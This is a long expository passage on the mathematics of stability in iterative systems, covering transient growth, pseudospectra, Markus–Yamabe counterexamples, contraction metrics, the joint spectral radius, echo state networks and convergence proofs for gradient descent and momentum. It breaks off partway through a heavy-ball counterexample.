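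Cătinaş gives a formula for a radius within which convergence to the fixed point is guaranteed. Suppose the norm of the Jacobian at the fixed point is at most q < 1, and the Jacobians at any two states within distance r₁ of that point differ by at most L times the distance between the states. Then every starting point closer to the fixed point than the smaller of r₁ and 2(1 − q)/L converges to it. For the squaring map, q = 0 and L = 2, so the formula gives the exact radius, 1. For the cubic map above, L is 30,000r₁, and the best choice of r₁ gives a radius of 0.0058, a little over half the true value of 0.01. The formula needs a bound on how the Jacobian varies over a whole neighbourhood, which ρ does not provide.

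A second method recovers the entire region of attraction in principle. Kaslik, Balint and colleagues prove in *An extension of the characterization of the domain of attraction* that for an analytic map (one given locally by power series) with ρ < 1 at the origin, the sum of squared distances from the origin along the future trajectory is a Lyapunov function on the whole region and grows without limit at its boundary. One of their examples is (x, y) → (xy + y, y³), where ρ is 0 and the region is the strip −1 < y < 1. As with Massera's V, computing the sum requires knowing the trajectories.

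Even a spectral radius ρ below 1 at every state, not only at the fixed point, does not guarantee convergence from every starting state.

### Growth before decay

Under B, the state (0, 1) grows to a length of 387 at steps 9 and 10, and at step 87 it is still longer than it was at the start. Such transient growth requires a non-normal matrix. A real matrix is normal if it commutes with its transpose. Normal matrices have perpendicular eigenvectors (complex ones if the matrix rotates) and satisfy ‖Aᵏ‖ = ρ(A)ᵏ. Plain gradient descent does not have this problem near a minimum because its update matrix there is symmetric, and symmetric matrices are normal.

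The earlier matrix with rows (0.5, 3) and (0, 0.8) shows the mechanism most clearly. Its eigenvectors (1, 0) and (10, 1) are less than 6 degrees apart. The short vector (0, 1) is the difference of two long ones, (10, 1) and (10, 0), which nearly cancel. One step multiplies the first by 0.8 and the second by 0.5. Both shrink, but they no longer nearly cancel, and their difference has length 3.1. B is the extreme case, in which the two eigenvectors coincide.

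Larger matrices can produce much more temporary growth, even when a single step stretches vectors only modestly. Ransford's *Super-identical pseudospectra* gives a 32-dimensional example in which one step stretches a vector by at most 1.24. The largest total stretch is about 4,400 after 40 steps and above a million after 200, but below 10⁻¹³ after 10,000. Someone who watched this system for 100 steps would conclude that it was unstable, while computing only its eigenvalues would not reveal the temporary growth.

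Transient growth also shrinks the region of attraction when the system is nonlinear. Take

x₁ → 0.9x₁ + 100x₂,  x₂ → 0.9x₂ + x₁².

The Jacobian at the origin is B. The state converges to the origin from (0, 0.0000002) but diverges from (0, 0.0000003), where x₁ grows enough for its square to replenish x₂, which then increases x₁ again. Without the term 100x₂, every starting state would converge. Without the quadratic term, the linear growth would be temporary. Together, the two terms leave a region of attraction less than a millionth wide in this direction.

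*Pseudospectra of Matrix Pencils for Transient Analysis of Differential-Algebraic Equations* (Embree and Keeler, 2016) describes this as a mechanism that can promote nonlinear instability. The best-known physical example is water flowing through a pipe. In continuous time, the condition corresponding to ρ < 1 is that every eigenvalue has negative real part. Pipe flow meets this condition at every speed, yet fast flow in real pipes becomes turbulent. According to *Nonnormality and pseudospectra* (Trefethen, 2018), three-dimensional disturbances undergo huge transient amplification, after which the nonlinear terms dominate.

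Engineers can face the same problem after they have stabilized a system's eigenvalues. *Spectra and Pseudospectra* (Trefethen and Embree, 2005) examines a 55-variable model of a Boeing 767 at a flutter condition, where feedback had moved every eigenvalue to the stable side. Trefethen and Embree judge that the remaining transients would likely make the system unstable in practice.

### Pseudospectra and the stability radius

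The eigenvalues of a non-normal matrix can also change a lot when the matrix changes slightly. If the zero in the bottom-left corner of B becomes δ, the eigenvalues become 0.9 ± 10√δ. Then δ = 0.0001 raises ρ to 1, and δ = 0.0004 raises it to 1.1.

The stability radius is the size, in spectral norm, of the smallest change to a matrix that brings ρ to 1 or above. For a matrix A with ρ < 1, it equals the minimum of the smallest singular value of zI − A over all complex z with |z| = 1. The radius is about 0.0001 for B and 0.1 for the diagonal matrix with both entries 0.9, a thousand times larger, though both matrices have the same ρ. An engineer who estimates a Jacobian from data to three decimal places could therefore certify the diagonal system but not B. The direction of the change also matters. Raising the 100 in B to 200 doubles the peak growth but leaves ρ at exactly 0.9.

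The ε-pseudospectrum collects all eigenvalues of A + E over every change E smaller than ε. Let ρ_ε(A) be the radius of the smallest disc around 0 that contains it. The Kreiss constant compares how far these eigenvalues protrude beyond the unit circle with the size of the change that puts them there:

K(A) = the largest value of (ρ_ε(A) − 1)/ε over all ε > 0.

Strictly this is a supremum. For B it is about 250, which comes from ε = 0.0004 and (1.1 − 1)/0.0004. The Kreiss matrix theorem then bounds the peak growth of any N × N matrix on both sides:

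K(A) ≤ maxₖ ‖Aᵏ‖ ≤ eN·K(A),

with e ≈ 2.718. For B the bounds are 250 and about 1,360, and the true peak is 387. Trefethen (2005) reads the lower bound off a plot for a 50-dimensional matrix: changes of size 0.0001 push its eigenvalues out to 1.0417, so its powers must reach a norm of at least 417.

The lower bound has a short proof. An equivalent definition of K(A) is the supremum of (|z| − 1)‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖ over |z| > 1, and the inverse expands into a series:

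(zI − A)⁻¹ = I/z + A/z² + A²/z³ + …

If every power of A has norm at most M, the series has norm at most M(1/|z| + 1/|z|² + …) = M/(|z| − 1). Multiplying by |z| − 1 gives K(A) ≤ M. So a system that is sensitive to small permanent changes must show transient growth even without those changes.

The upper bound is less useful for large systems because it includes a factor of N. *Operators with small Kreiss constants* (Chalmoukis, Tsikalas and Yakubovich, 2025) shows that some dependence on N is unavoidable. Even for matrices with Kreiss constants barely above 1, the worst-case growth increases with N at least as fast as any fixed power of log N. Computing the constant also takes a lot of work. *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix* (Mitchell, 2019) gave the first algorithms guaranteed to find it to any accuracy, and the faster versions take on the order of N⁴ operations on average. Ordinary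 optimisation is much faster but may stop at a local maximum, which gives a valid lower bound on the growth but not the upper bound that a safety argument needs.

### Estimating ρ in a large system

A state of a million numbers has a Jacobian J with a trillion entries, too many to store in most settings. Automatic differentiation can still compute the product Jv for a given vector v, with about as much computation as a few evaluations of F. Power iteration uses only these products. It starts from a random unit vector v, computes Jv, records its length, rescales it to length 1 and repeats.

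If one eigenvalue λ₁ is larger in absolute value than all others, its eigenvector gradually dominates v, and the recorded length approaches |λ₁| = ρ. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) assumes such an eigenvalue to prove that its estimator converges. The error in the recorded length eventually shrinks like (|λ₂|/|λ₁|)ᵏ, where λ₂ is the next largest eigenvalue. Each tenfold gain in accuracy takes about 4 steps when the two eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, but about 227 when they are 0.99 and 0.98. Iterating several vectors together helps when the leading eigenvalues are close, and *Inexact iterative numerical linear algebra for neural network-based spectral estimation* (2023) does this for a related problem.

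The test is easier to apply to gradient descent. Its Jacobian is I − ηH, where H is the Hessian, and this matrix is symmetric, so complex eigenvalues and transient growth do not arise. Each Jacobian-vector product is v − ηHv, which *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2021) computes by backpropagation without forming H. During training, the iteration can also start from the previous step's eigenvector. *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) reports that 1 to 3 iterations are then generally enough for the Hessian, because its eigenvectors change slowly.

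Stopping power iteration too early after a random start can make it miss an instability. Suppose a symmetric Jacobian J has one eigenvalue of 1.05 and 9,999 eigenvalues of 0.9. A typical random vector has only a ten-thousandth of its squared length in the unstable direction. The estimate of the spectral radius is about 0.91 after 20 steps and does not pass 1 until about step 33. Some work on language models takes a single step, which measures little more than how far J stretches one random vector.

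For non-normal matrices, power iteration can instead overestimate the spectral radius. Applied to B from (0, 1), it gives an estimate of 100 at the first step and 1.8 at the second. The estimate falls below 1 only around step 10 and is still 0.909 at step 100. The error after k steps shrinks like 1/k because B has only one independent eigenvector.

A leading pair of complex eigenvalues can prevent the reading from settling at all. The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (−0.4, 0) has eigenvalues ±0.894i. Starting from (1, 0), the recorded lengths alternate between 0.4 and 2 forever, so a researcher could report either strong stability or strong instability depending on whether the last step was odd or even. The geometric mean of the two is 0.894, the correct answer. Averaging the logarithms of the lengths over many steps fixes the problem in general, for almost any starting vector, and is Gelfand's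 formula in another form. (A pure rotation scaled by 0.9 causes no trouble, because it shrinks every vector by the same factor.)

Software sometimes computes products with the transpose Jᵀ instead of J. This does not change ρ, because the two matrices have the same eigenvalues. Alternating between J and Jᵀ, however, estimates the spectral norm, and *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) uses this method to regularise networks. For B, iterating with either matrix alone converges to 0.9, while alternating converges to 100. *SILVA Networks as Structured Implicit Layers and Vector Attractors* (2026), which estimates ρ at a network's fixed point from transpose products, accordingly treats ρ as an indicator of local stability and not as a certificate that each step contracts distances.

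An estimate of ρ below 1 does not prove that ρ < 1, because the starting vector may have had almost no component in an unstable direction. A proof needs a certificate, such as a matrix P that solves the Lyapunov equation or a power k with a verified bound ‖Jᵏ‖ < 1. Finding either one usually takes far more computation than a few dozen matrix-vector products.

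## From one point to every starting point, and from one rule to many

For a map of one variable, requiring ρ(J) < 1 at every state extends the spectral radius test beyond the neighbourhood of a fixed point. If |F′| < 1 everywhere and F has a fixed point, the mean value theorem shows that every step brings the state closer to it, so the distance to the fixed point is a Lyapunov function. With more variables, some trajectories can escape to infinity even when ρ(J) < 1 at every state.

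### The Markus–Yamabe conjecture

Lawrence Markus and Hidehiko Yamabe raised the question for continuous time in 1960. Suppose dx/dt = f(x) has a fixed point at the origin, and all eigenvalues of the Jacobian of f have negative real part at every state. They conjectured that every trajectory then converges to the origin. Meisters and Olech proved this conjecture for polynomial systems in the plane in 1988, and Feßler, Gutiérrez and Glutsyuk independently proved it for all smooth planar systems a few years later. Bernat and Llibre showed that it is false in four dimensions by constructing a system that meets the condition but has a trajectory that follows a closed loop forever.

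Cima, van den Essen and colleagues, in *A polynomial counterexample to the Markus-Yamabe Conjecture*, settled the three-dimensional case in 1997. With u = x + yz, their system is

dx/dt = −x + zu²,  dy/dt = −y − u²,  dz/dt = −z.

All three eigenvalues of the Jacobian equal −1 at every state, yet the solution x = 18e^t, y = −12e^(2t), z = e^(−t) escapes to infinity.

Closed loops in polynomial systems took longer to find. In a review of the four-dimensional example, Meisters wrote that they were "surely impossible" under the eigenvalue condition, though he added that this remained to be proved. In *A family of Hurwitz polynomial vector fields in $\mathbb{R}^3$*, Castañeda and Rebollo-Perdomo (2026) found a family of three-dimensional polynomial systems with such loops. The origin attracts nearby states, and so does a circle of radius 2 around the z-axis. A trajectory that starts near the circle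 stays bounded and never settles, even though the Jacobian satisfies the eigenvalue condition at every state the trajectory visits.

The conjecture does hold for gradient flow in any dimension, but this is of limited use for training. The Jacobian of gradient flow is minus the Hessian, so the condition requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction at every setting of the weights. Such a loss has at most one minimum, while a neural network's loss usually has many, since swapping two hidden units leaves the network's outputs unchanged. For gradient descent, whose Jacobian is also symmetric, ρ < 1 everywhere gives convergence to the minimum if there is one, but it too requires the loss to curve upwards everywhere.

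### A map with every eigenvalue equal to ½

Joseph LaSalle proposed the version for maps, with ρ(J) < 1 at every state, in 1976. Castañeda and Guíñez (2011), in *The Discrete and Continuous Markus–Yamabe Stability Conjectures*, set out where each version holds:

| Systems | Continuous time | Discrete steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One variable | true | true |
| Two variables, polynomial | true | true |
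| Two variables, smooth | true | false |
| Three or more variables | false | false |
| Triangular, any number of variables | true | true |

In a triangular system, the first variable evolves on its own and each later variable depends only on itself and the variables before it, so the variables can settle one after another.

The three-dimensional counterexample of Cima and colleagues for maps is simple enough to check by hand. Again let u = x + yz. Each step takes

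(x, y, z) → (x/2 + zu², y/2 − u², z/2).

The Jacobian has rows

(½ + 2zu, 2z²u, u² + 2yzu)
(−2u, ½ − 2zu, −2yu)
(0, 0, ½).

The last row contributes the eigenvalue ½. The upper-left two-by-two block has trace 1 and determinant (½ + 2zu)(½ − 2zu) + 4z²u² = ¼, so both of its eigenvalues are also ½. The spectral radius is therefore ½ at every state, far below the threshold.

Now start from (147/32, −63/32, 1).

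| Step | x | y | z | u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.59 | −1.97 | 1 | 2.63 |
| 1 | 9.19 | −7.88 | 0.5 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 18.38 | −31.5 | 0.25 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 36.75 | −126 | 0.125 | 21 |

At each step x doubles, y quadruples and z halves, and this continues forever. After t steps, u is (21/8)·2ᵗ, zu² is (441/64)·2ᵗ and x/2 is (147/64)·2ᵗ. The last two add up to (588/64)·2ᵗ, which is twice the current x, so x doubles again. The same substitution shows that y quadruples again.

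The growth comes from an incomplete cancellation. If z stayed constant, the two zu² terms would cancel, and the new u would be (x/2 + zu²) + z(y/2 − u²) = u/2. But z halves during the step, so the new u is x/2 + yz/4 + zu²/2, and the remaining zu²/2 affects the next step. The eigenvalues at a single state don't account for this, because they describe what would happen if the Jacobian at that state applied at every step.

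The origin still attracts nearby states, and the escaping trajectory lies on the edge of its region of attraction. Starting from x = 4.5 with the same y and z, the state converges to the origin, but y first falls to about −24,000. Starting from x = 4.7, the state diverges even faster than in the table.

For general smooth maps, two variables are enough. Alarcón, Castro and Labouriau (2012), in *A local but not global attractor for a Zn-symmetric map*, analyse an example due to Wiesław Szlenk:

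(x, y) → (−ky³, kx³)/(1 + x² + y²), with k between 1 and about 1.15.

All eigenvalues have absolute value below k√3/2, which is less than 1. But for k = 1.1, the state (√10, 0) moves to (0, √10), then (−√10, 0), then (0, −√10), and then back to (√10, 0). From any point farther out on either axis, the state spirals to infinity.

### One measure of distance for every state

These examples are impossible if a single measure of distance shrinks at every state. A map F is a contraction if there are a distance d and a number q < 1 such that

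d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ q·d(x, y) for every pair of states x and y.

Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that every trajectory converges to it. The space must have no missing points, which is true of lists of real numbers with any norm. The gap between successive states shrinks by the factor q each time, so the gaps add up to a finite total and the trajectory has a limit, which must be a fixed point because F is continuous. There cannot be two fixed points, because one step would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place.

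The theorem applies even if the fixed point is not known beforehand, and a single step is enough to compute an error bound. The distance from xₜ to the fixed point is at most d(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)/(1 − q). If q = 0.9 and the step from xₜ to xₜ₊₁ moved the state by 0.01, the fixed point is within 0.1 of xₜ.

The factor q has to be the same for all pairs. The map x → √(1 + x²) has a slope strictly between −1 and 1 everywhere, so it brings any two states closer together, but the slope approaches ±1 far from zero. The map has no fixed point, and starting from 0, the states are 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2 and so on, growing without bound.

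A smooth map F is a contraction if there is one norm in which its Jacobian satisfies ‖J(x)‖ ≤ q < 1 at every state x. The displacement between F(x) and F(y) is the displacement between x and y multiplied by an average of the Jacobians along the segment joining them. If each Jacobian has norm at most q, so does their average, and a product of t of these averages has norm at most qᵗ. Distances after t steps are therefore at most qᵗ times their original size. Averaging or multiplying matrices does not generally preserve bounds on their spectral radius, so the same argument does not work with the spectral radius in place of the norm.

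The condition in the Markus–Yamabe question, ρ(J(x)) < 1 at every x, guarantees only that each J(x) shrinks every vector in some norm, and that norm may depend on x. A displacement can therefore shrink in the current state's norm and still be larger when measured in the next state's norm. In the map with eigenvalues ½, this happens at every step of the escaping trajectory.

Contraction theory allows the measure of distance to vary from state to state, provided that the bookkeeping is right. Let P(x) be a positive definite matrix that measures small displacements at x, bounded above and below over the whole state space. The requirement is that

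J(x)ᵀ P(F(x)) J(x) ≤ q² P(x) at every state,

where the inequality means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. The eigenvalue condition gives only a P(x) with J(x)ᵀP(x)J(x) < P(x). The displacement after the step sits at F(x), so P(F(x)) is the matrix that has to measure it. *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis* gives an equivalent test using singular values and notes a converse: whenever all trajectories converge to one another exponentially, a suitable P exists. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) makes the same equivalence the starting point of its tutorial.

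A linear map is a contraction in some norm exactly when ρ < 1. For nonlinear maps, contraction is a much stronger condition than stability of a fixed point. It rules out a second fixed point and any cycle, so a memory cell that must hold either a 0 or a 1 cannot be a contraction on its whole state space. Finding P is a search problem, like finding V, but it is harder because P is a matrix at each state rather than a number. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports the first formally certified contraction metrics for a discrete-time system with a neural-network controller.

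As *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) states it, contraction allows the update map to change over time, and any two trajectories under the same sequence of maps approach each other at a geometric rate. There may be no fixed point for them to converge to. The argument fails if the maps contract in different norms.

### When the rule changes: the joint spectral radius

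The matrices A, with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and B, with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), both have ρ = 0, and applying either one twice sends every state to zero. But B takes (1, 0) to (0, 2), and A takes (0, 2) to (4, 0). The product AB therefore has spectral radius 4, and a system that starts at (1, 0) and alternates between the two stable rules, B first, doubles the length of its state at every step.

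The joint spectral radius measures the worst growth rate that any order of rules can produce. For a finite set of matrices it is

lim (k → ∞) of the largest ‖Mₖ⋯M₂M₁‖^(1/k),

where the maximum runs over all products of k matrices from the set, repeats included. For a set with one member this is Gelfand's formula, and the joint spectral radius is just ρ. For A and B it is 2. Every sequence of choices brings every state to zero exactly when the joint spectral radius is below 1, and this in turn happens exactly when a single norm exists in which every matrix in the set shrinks all vectors by at least a fixed factor. This is the same common measure of distance that contraction needs.

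The products of any fixed length k give a lower and an upper bound on the joint spectral radius. The lower bound is the largest spectral radius among these products, raised to the power 1/k, and the upper bound is their largest norm, raised to the same power. For A and B, both bounds equal 2 at k = 2. In general the gap can close slowly as k grows, and even two matrices have about a million products of length 20.

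A single nonlinear rule can produce the same effect, because its Jacobian changes as the state moves. In Szlenk's map with k = 1.1, the Jacobian at (√10, 0) has rows (0, 0) and (1.18, 0), and the Jacobian at (0, √10) has rows (0, −1.18) and (0, 0). Each has spectral radius 0, but their product has spectral radius 1.40, so two steps along the cycle amplify a small displacement by up to 40%.

Deidda, Guglielmi and Tudisco (2025) point out in *Nonlinear Joint Spectral Radius* that, for a nonlinear system, the joint spectral radius of all the Jacobians is only an upper bound on the growth of small displacements. The next Jacobian depends on where the state has moved, so many of the products in the definition can never occur along a real trajectory. A value above 1 therefore does not prove that small displacements grow.

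Deidda and colleagues instead define a joint spectral radius for the nonlinear maps themselves. The maps act on a cone, such as the vectors with no negative entries, and must be order-preserving and subhomogeneous. Order-preserving means that raising some entries of the input never lowers an entry of the output. Subhomogeneous means that multiplying the input by λ ≥ 1 multiplies the output by at most λ. The size ‖f‖ of a map is the largest length of its output over all inputs of length at most 1. The definition above then carries over, with compositions of maps in place of matrix products. They prove that every sequence of maps from a bounded family drives all states to zero at a uniform geometric rate exactly when this joint spectral radius is below 1.

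They also apply the theory to neural networks by treating each layer as a map and training as the process that picks the sequence of maps. If the joint spectral radius of the permitted layers is r, then for any ε > 0, the distance between two nearby inputs after k layers is at most C(r + ε)ᵏ times the original distance, where the constant C depends on the inputs and on ε. They propose this as a bound on sensitivity to adversarial inputs and on exploding gradients, sharper than the usual bounds based on Euclidean norms.

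The assumptions exclude most networks in use. A layer with nonnegative weights and biases and a ReLU activation satisfies them, but negative weights generally break the order condition, and ordinary language models have weights of both signs. Deidda and colleagues also describe a joint spectral radius below 1 as necessary for global convergence in deep equilibrium models, which are networks that output a fixed point of a layer. That claim is too broad. The map x → 0.5x + 1 on the nonnegative numbers satisfies both of their conditions and converges to 2 from every start, but its spectral radius in their sense is exactly 1, because the largest output after k steps from inputs up to 1 approaches 2, and the k-th root of that output tends to 1. Their criterion detects convergence to zero. A network whose state always converges to zero loses the information in its input, so it's not obvious that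 r should be far below 1 in a deep model.

### Typical growth: Lyapunov exponents

The joint spectral radius assumes that an adversary picks the order of the rules. Often chance picks it, as when each training step uses a random batch of data. Suppose that xₜ₊₁ = Fₜ(xₜ), with Fₜ drawn at random at each step, and let Jₜ be the Jacobian of Fₜ at xₜ. The largest Lyapunov exponent is

λ = lim (t → ∞) of (1/t) log ‖Jₜ₋₁⋯J₁J₀‖.

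λ is the long-run average growth rate of a small displacement, on a logarithmic scale. Furstenberg and Kesten proved in 1960 that for matrices drawn independently from one distribution, this limit exists and is the same for almost every run, under the mild condition that very large matrices are rare enough. For one fixed matrix, λ = log ρ. If λ is negative, small displacements typically die out.

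Typical and worst-case growth can be completely different. If a coin flip chooses between A and B at each step, the same matrix eventually comes up twice in a row and the product becomes zero. So λ = −∞, although the joint spectral radius is 2. The expected norm stays at 2 for every t, because only two of the 2ᵗ possible sequences, the alternating ones, give a nonzero product, and each has norm 2ᵗ. Nearly every run reaches zero within a few steps, but the rare exceptions are large enough to keep the average from falling. A negative Lyapunov exponent therefore gives little reassurance if those exceptions are the accidents one wants to prevent.

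For nonlinear maps the exponent can also depend on the starting state, and it describes only nearby trajectories. The map x → tanh(2x) has stable fixed points at about 0.957 and −0.957. Trajectories from 0.1 and −0.1 both have an exponent of about −1.8, but they converge to opposite fixed points.

### Reservoir networks and the echo state property

Echo state networks are a case in which many people used a spectral radius condition as a guarantee that it does not give. The core of such a network is a reservoir, a set of units with random connections that training never changes. Its state x follows

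xₜ₊₁ = tanh(Wxₜ + W_in uₜ₊₁),

where u is the input, W and W_in are matrices of weights, and tanh acts on each unit separately. Training adjusts only a linear readout from the state. This works only if the reservoir has fading memory, so that its state comes to depend on recent inputs and not on where it started. The precise form is the echo state property: the whole past sequence of inputs determines the present state uniquely.

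*The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks* (Jaeger, 2001) proves that a network has the echo state property for every input if the largest singular value of its weight matrix W, the spectral norm, is below 1. The state update is then a contraction, since tanh never increases the difference between two numbers. The paper also proves that if the spectral radius ρ(W) is above 1, the property fails for any set of inputs that includes zero, because the state x = 0 is then unstable. Neither result covers networks whose spectral norm is at least 1 but whose spectral radius is at most 1. Here Jaeger relied on experience, reporting that every standard network he had tried with ρ(W) < 1 had echo states. The spectral norm condition was too strict for practical use because it makes the influence of past inputs fade very quickly. So people scaled W until ρ(W) was just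 below 1, and over time this heuristic came to be treated as a theorem.

Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel (2012), in *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property*, showed with a two-unit reservoir that a spectral radius below 1 does not guarantee the echo state property. Their W has rows (0, 10) and (−0.012, 1.1), and ρ(W) is 0.977. With zero input the origin is stable, as the spectral radius test predicts, but the states near (0.999, 0.438) and (−0.999, −0.438) are stable too. Starting from (0, 0.05), the network returns to the origin. Starting from (0, 0.1), it goes to (0.999, 0.438) and stays there, so its final state depends on where it started.

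The second unit excites itself with weight 1.1, which alone would make it unstable. It also drives the first unit, which inhibits it in return, and near the origin this inhibition is just enough to stabilize the second unit. But tanh cannot exceed 1, so once the first unit saturates, the inhibition stops growing while the self-excitation continues. In the Jacobian, saturation multiplies the first row of W by a number near 0. This raises the spectral radius to nearly 1.1, so the reservoir would fail the test there even though it passes at the origin. Yildiz and colleagues also found a four-unit network with ρ = 0.955 that keeps oscillating with no input.

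Their replacement condition, diagonal Schur stability, is a Lyapunov condition with one extra restriction. There must be a diagonal matrix P with positive entries such that WᵀPW − P is negative definite. If z is the difference between two states that receive the same input, the next difference is LWz, where L is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1 that depends on the states. Because P is diagonal, zᵀPz is a weighted sum of squares, and shrinking individual coordinates can only reduce it. So

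(LWz)ᵀP(LWz) ≤ (Wz)ᵀP(Wz) < zᵀPz for every nonzero z,

whatever L is. A single norm therefore shrinks at every state and for every input, which makes the network a contraction. Without the restriction to diagonal P, the first inequality can fail, as it must for the two-unit example, where ρ(W) < 1 guarantees some P but not a diagonal one.

Several conditions that are easier to check imply this one. One is that ρ(W) < 1 and W is symmetric, triangular or free of negative entries. Another is that ρ(|W|) < 1, where |W| replaces each entry of W by its absolute value. In the two-unit example ρ(|W|) is 1.2, so the condition correctly gives no guarantee. To satisfy ρ(|W|) < 1, Yildiz and colleagues draw random nonnegative weights, scale them until ρ < 1, and then flip the signs of as many as desired. LaSalle proposed a similar condition for general maps, that ρ(|J(x)|) < 1 at every state. The reservoir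 version is safer because the single matrix |W| bounds all the Jacobians. *Some open problems in low dimensional dynamical systems* (Gasull, 2020) still lists LaSalle's condition as an open question, even for two variables.

The old heuristic usually works, and *Nonlinear system modeling with random matrices* (2012) offers an explanation, which is that the update of a randomly drawn reservoir with ρ < 1 contracts with high probability. *A local Echo State Property through the largest Lyapunov exponent* (2014) cautions that such a probabilistic result does not show that the network contracts all pairs of states at all times, which a guarantee would require. The two-unit example is also far from a typical random draw, because one of its weights is about 800 times the size of another.

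A spectral radius above 1 does not rule out fading memory either, because a strong input pushes the units into the flat parts of tanh, where differences shrink. *Edge of stability echo state networks* (2023) therefore treats the echo state property as belonging to the reservoir and its input together. Yildiz and colleagues suggest redefining it relative to a random input process, so that it only has to hold with probability 1, though they say this makes it much harder to analyse. *Chasing the Echo State Property* (2018) proposes an empirical index instead. Even a single unit of weight 2 shows the dependence on the input. Under a constant input of 1, its update is x → tanh(2x + 1), and every start converges to about 0.995. If the input drops to 0, the update becomes tanh(2x), and the unit has two stable states again.

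## Convergence proofs for training algorithms and their assumptions

A reservoir network's recurrent weights stay fixed, but in ordinary training the weights are the state of the dynamical system. For plain gradient descent, the training loss serves as the Lyapunov function. The convergence proof is short, but most changes practitioners make to the algorithm violate one of its assumptions.

### The descent lemma

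Let f be the training loss, and suppose its gradient has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that ‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖ ≤ L‖v − w‖ for all weights v and w. For a twice-differentiable loss, this means that every curvature lies between −L and L. Integrating the slope along the segment from w to v gives

f(v) ≤ f(w) + ∇f(w)·(v − w) + (L/2)‖v − w‖².

Now let v be the result of a gradient step, v = w − η∇f(w). The inequality becomes the descent lemma:

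f(v) ≤ f(w) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f(w)‖².

If 0 < η < 2/L, the loss falls at every step except where the gradient is zero. The threshold is the same as for a single weight on a quadratic loss.

If the loss never goes below some value f_low, its total decrease over the run is at most f(w₀) − f_low. The squared gradient norms therefore have a finite sum, and the gradients tend to zero. With η = 1/L, the smallest squared gradient norm in the first T steps is at most 2L(f(w₀) − f_low)/T. For L = 10 and f(w₀) − f_low = 2.5, at least one of the first 5,000 steps has a gradient norm of at most 0.1, and at least one of the first 500,000 has a norm of at most 0.01.

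The proof does not show that training reaches a good minimum. The loss x⁴/4 − x²/2 + x/10 has minima near x = −1.05 and x = 0.95, with losses of about −0.35 and −0.15. Gradient descent started at x = 0.2 with η = 0.1 converges to the second, which is worse. The gradient also vanishes at saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. Saddle points are less of a problem because a direction of negative curvature gives the Jacobian I − ηH an eigenvalue above 1, which makes the saddle unstable. On the loss ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y² with η = 0.1, a trajectory from (1, 0) converges to the saddle at the origin, but one from (1, 0.000001) leaves it after about 150 steps.

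The weights need not converge. The classification loss log(1 + e^(−w)) has no minimum because it approaches 0 as w increases but never reaches it. Gradient descent from w = 0 with η = 1 reaches w ≈ 13.8 after a million steps, with a gradient near 10⁻⁶, and w continues to grow without bound.

The Lipschitz premise fails for a loss as simple as x⁴, whose curvature 12x² is unbounded. With η = 0.1, gradient descent converges from 2 but diverges from 3, moving to −7.8, then 182, then −2.4 million. The proof still works if L bounds the curvature only where the loss is no higher than at the start, because a step with η < 2/L cannot leave that region. The safe learning rate then depends on the starting weights. From 3, for example, L is 108, so η must be below 0.0185.

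### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

To prove that the loss reaches its global minimum f*, one needs a reason why the gradient cannot be small while the loss is still high. Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz independently proposed such a condition in 1963. For some μ > 0 and every w,

½‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ μ(f(w) − f*).

Every point with zero gradient is then a global minimum. Substituting the condition into the descent lemma with η = 1/L gives

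f(wₜ₊₁) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L)(f(wₜ) − f*).

With μ = 1 and L = 25, the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks by at least 4% per step. It halves within 17 steps and falls by a factor of a million within 339. With L = 10,000, the millionfold reduction may take about 138,000 steps. The gradients also shrink geometrically, so the weights travel a finite total distance and converge to a single point.

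The condition does not require convexity. The function x² + 3 sin²x curves downward around x = π/2 but satisfies the condition with μ = 0.17. The set of minima can also be a curve or a surface, as it often is for a network with more weights than training examples.

The smallest "deep" network multiplies its input by a weight a and then a weight b. If the target is 1 for an input of 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², and half its squared gradient equals (a² + b²) times the loss. The condition therefore holds with μ = 4 wherever a² + b² ≥ 4. It fails at the origin, a saddle where the gradient is zero and the loss is ½. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so a path starting at (2, 0) never enters the region where a² + b² < 4, and it therefore converges to zero loss. Proofs that very wide networks reach zero training error are similar. They establish a bound of this kind near the random starting weights,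 then show that training ends before the weights leave that neighbourhood.

### Momentum

Polyak's heavy-ball method adds a fraction β of the previous movement to each step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η∇f(xₜ) + β(xₜ − xₜ₋₁).

With momentum, the state is the pair (xₜ, xₜ₋₁), and the loss can rise between steps. In continuous time, the method behaves like a ball rolling with friction. The ball's total energy, the loss plus ½‖velocity‖², decreases, so it replaces the loss as the Lyapunov function. In the discrete method, this energy is not guaranteed to decrease.

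Suppose all curvatures lie between 1 and 25. Polyak's formulas then give η = 1/9 and β = 4/9. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, the Jacobian has rows ((13 − λ)/9, −4/9) and (1, 0), and its eigenvalues solve

z² − ((13 − λ)/9)z + 4/9 = 0.

For every λ from 1 to 25, both solutions have absolute value 2/3. The best fixed learning rate for plain gradient descent gives 24/26, or about 0.92. In the long run, heavy-ball needs about 34 steps to reduce the distance by a factor of a million, while gradient descent needs about 173.

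Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, showed that this speed does not carry over to other convex losses. Their example has one weight and the gradient

- 25x for x below 1,
- x + 24 for x from 1 to 2,
- 25x − 24 for x above 2.

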